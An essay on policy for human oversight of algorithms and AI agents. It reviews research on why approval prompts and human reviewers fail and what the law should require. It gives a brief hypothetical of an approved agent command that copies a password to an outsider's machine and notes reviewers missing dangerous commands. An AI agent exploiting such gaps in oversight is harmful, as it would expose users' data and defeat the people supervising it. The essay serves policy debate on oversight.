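Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) focuses on that weakness. Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies also do harm, because they make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt. An agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility for the results.

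An oversight rule could increase the total number of errors if an official catches only a few of them but the official's presence persuades the agency to use a system it would otherwise have rejected. This is a more serious objection than that oversight sometimes fails. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint about people who see a human in charge and conclude "I don't have to worry about AI anymore".

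Article 14 of the EU AI Act describes human oversight as a way to reduce risks that may remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, so oversight should not excuse a bad system. Regulators may or may not enforce it that way.

Green's evidence also concerns officials who use algorithms to help make decisions about other people. A developer, by contrast, may have information the software lacks, such as which branches to delete, and oversight can work if the prompt lets them use it. Still, Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a company that relies on approvals should have to show that its own reviewers do better.

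Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, give evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. For AI agents, this would move part of the human decision to before adoption, when people can study test results instead of answering a prompt in a few seconds. The process would be slow, though, and the agency would have to repeat some of it whenever the model changed.

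### Madeleine Elish's argument about blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they had little control, which protects the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a confusing situation.

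An approval prompt could have the same effect. If a developer approves `python3 setup.py` and the script copies a password to a stranger's computer, the log records the approval but may not show that the prompt gave the developer no way of knowing what the script would do.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, apply Elish's idea to agents, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that to oversee a system effectively, people must understand it adequately, see enough of what it is doing, have meaningful control over it and be able to intervene in time. The developer in the example could intervene, but didn't know or see enough to do so well. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give overseers time, training and the authority to halt an agent, withdraw its credentials or contest its output. They also want organisations that deploy agents to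 require access to the vendor's records after an incident.

Removing the approval gate might not protect the developer either, because after an accident an employer could just as easily ask why the developer had let the agent run unattended. A better reply to Elish is to match responsibility to control. A person who approves an action would be responsible for dangers that the approval prompt made clear. The company that designed the prompt would be responsible for what it left out, and the manager would be responsible for a workload that nobody could review properly.

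PwC Singapore divides responsibility along these lines for agents that draft internal reports. The owner of each use is responsible for whether it is appropriate, the development team is responsible for the safeguards, and staff who use a draft are responsible for checking it. The staff still make the last check and could get most of the blame, but an investigator would know who else to question.

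Measuring reviewers could make Elish's problem worse. IMDA suggests using data to find reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm, because such differences may signal compromised oversight. But if most of a team approves requests without reading them, the outlier might be the one person who does read them. Managers would need to examine the actual decisions before drawing conclusions.

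### Should the law require approval?

Anthropic, the company behind Claude Code, argued in its February 2026 study of how people use agents that it was too early to mandate specific forms of interaction. It said a rule requiring people to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants regulators to focus on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

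Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument, because mandatory pauses would make its agents less attractive. It based the argument on its finding that experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. That shows what users prefer, which may not be what is safest. Anthropic also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, since people can test and compare the results before releasing them. In work where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it, the shift from approving to interrupting may be slower or take a different form. Many uses that Article 14 covers, such as hiring, are closer to that kind of work.

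None of the four documents requires approval of every action, and IMDA calls continuous oversight of all workflows impractical at scale. The disagreement is over whether the law should require approval for a short list of actions, such as payments, permanent deletions and messages to outsiders. Anthropic's objection to mandating specific forms of interaction seems to cover this too, but its argument about friction is much weaker for so few actions, since less than 1 per cent of the actions in its API sample appeared irreversible.

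The best argument for firm requirements is that the people who can skip approval are often not the ones who suffer when something goes wrong. A customer whose records an agent deletes had no say in whether the company used auto-approve. Competition also pushes companies to remove pauses, because a cautious vendor can lose customers to a faster one. A legal requirement would bind both. Passi and Singh defend approvals and reviews as friction that preserves judgment when work speeds up. An inspector can also check whether an approval gate exists, while a company can easily claim that someone was "in a position to intervene".

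An inspector can't tell from an approval log whether anyone read the request. A law that leaves the final decision to an employee could also prevent a company from using a better reviewer. If software catches more dangerous payments than employees do, such a law could make payments less safe.

Lawmakers could instead require a result and let each company choose how to review the actions on the list. The company would test its reviewers with planted requests and report their miss and false alarm rates. It could then use software wherever software did better than people, except for decisions that the law reserves for a person so that someone is answerable. An independent body would have to design the tests, because a company could limit its own tests to requests that were easy to catch.
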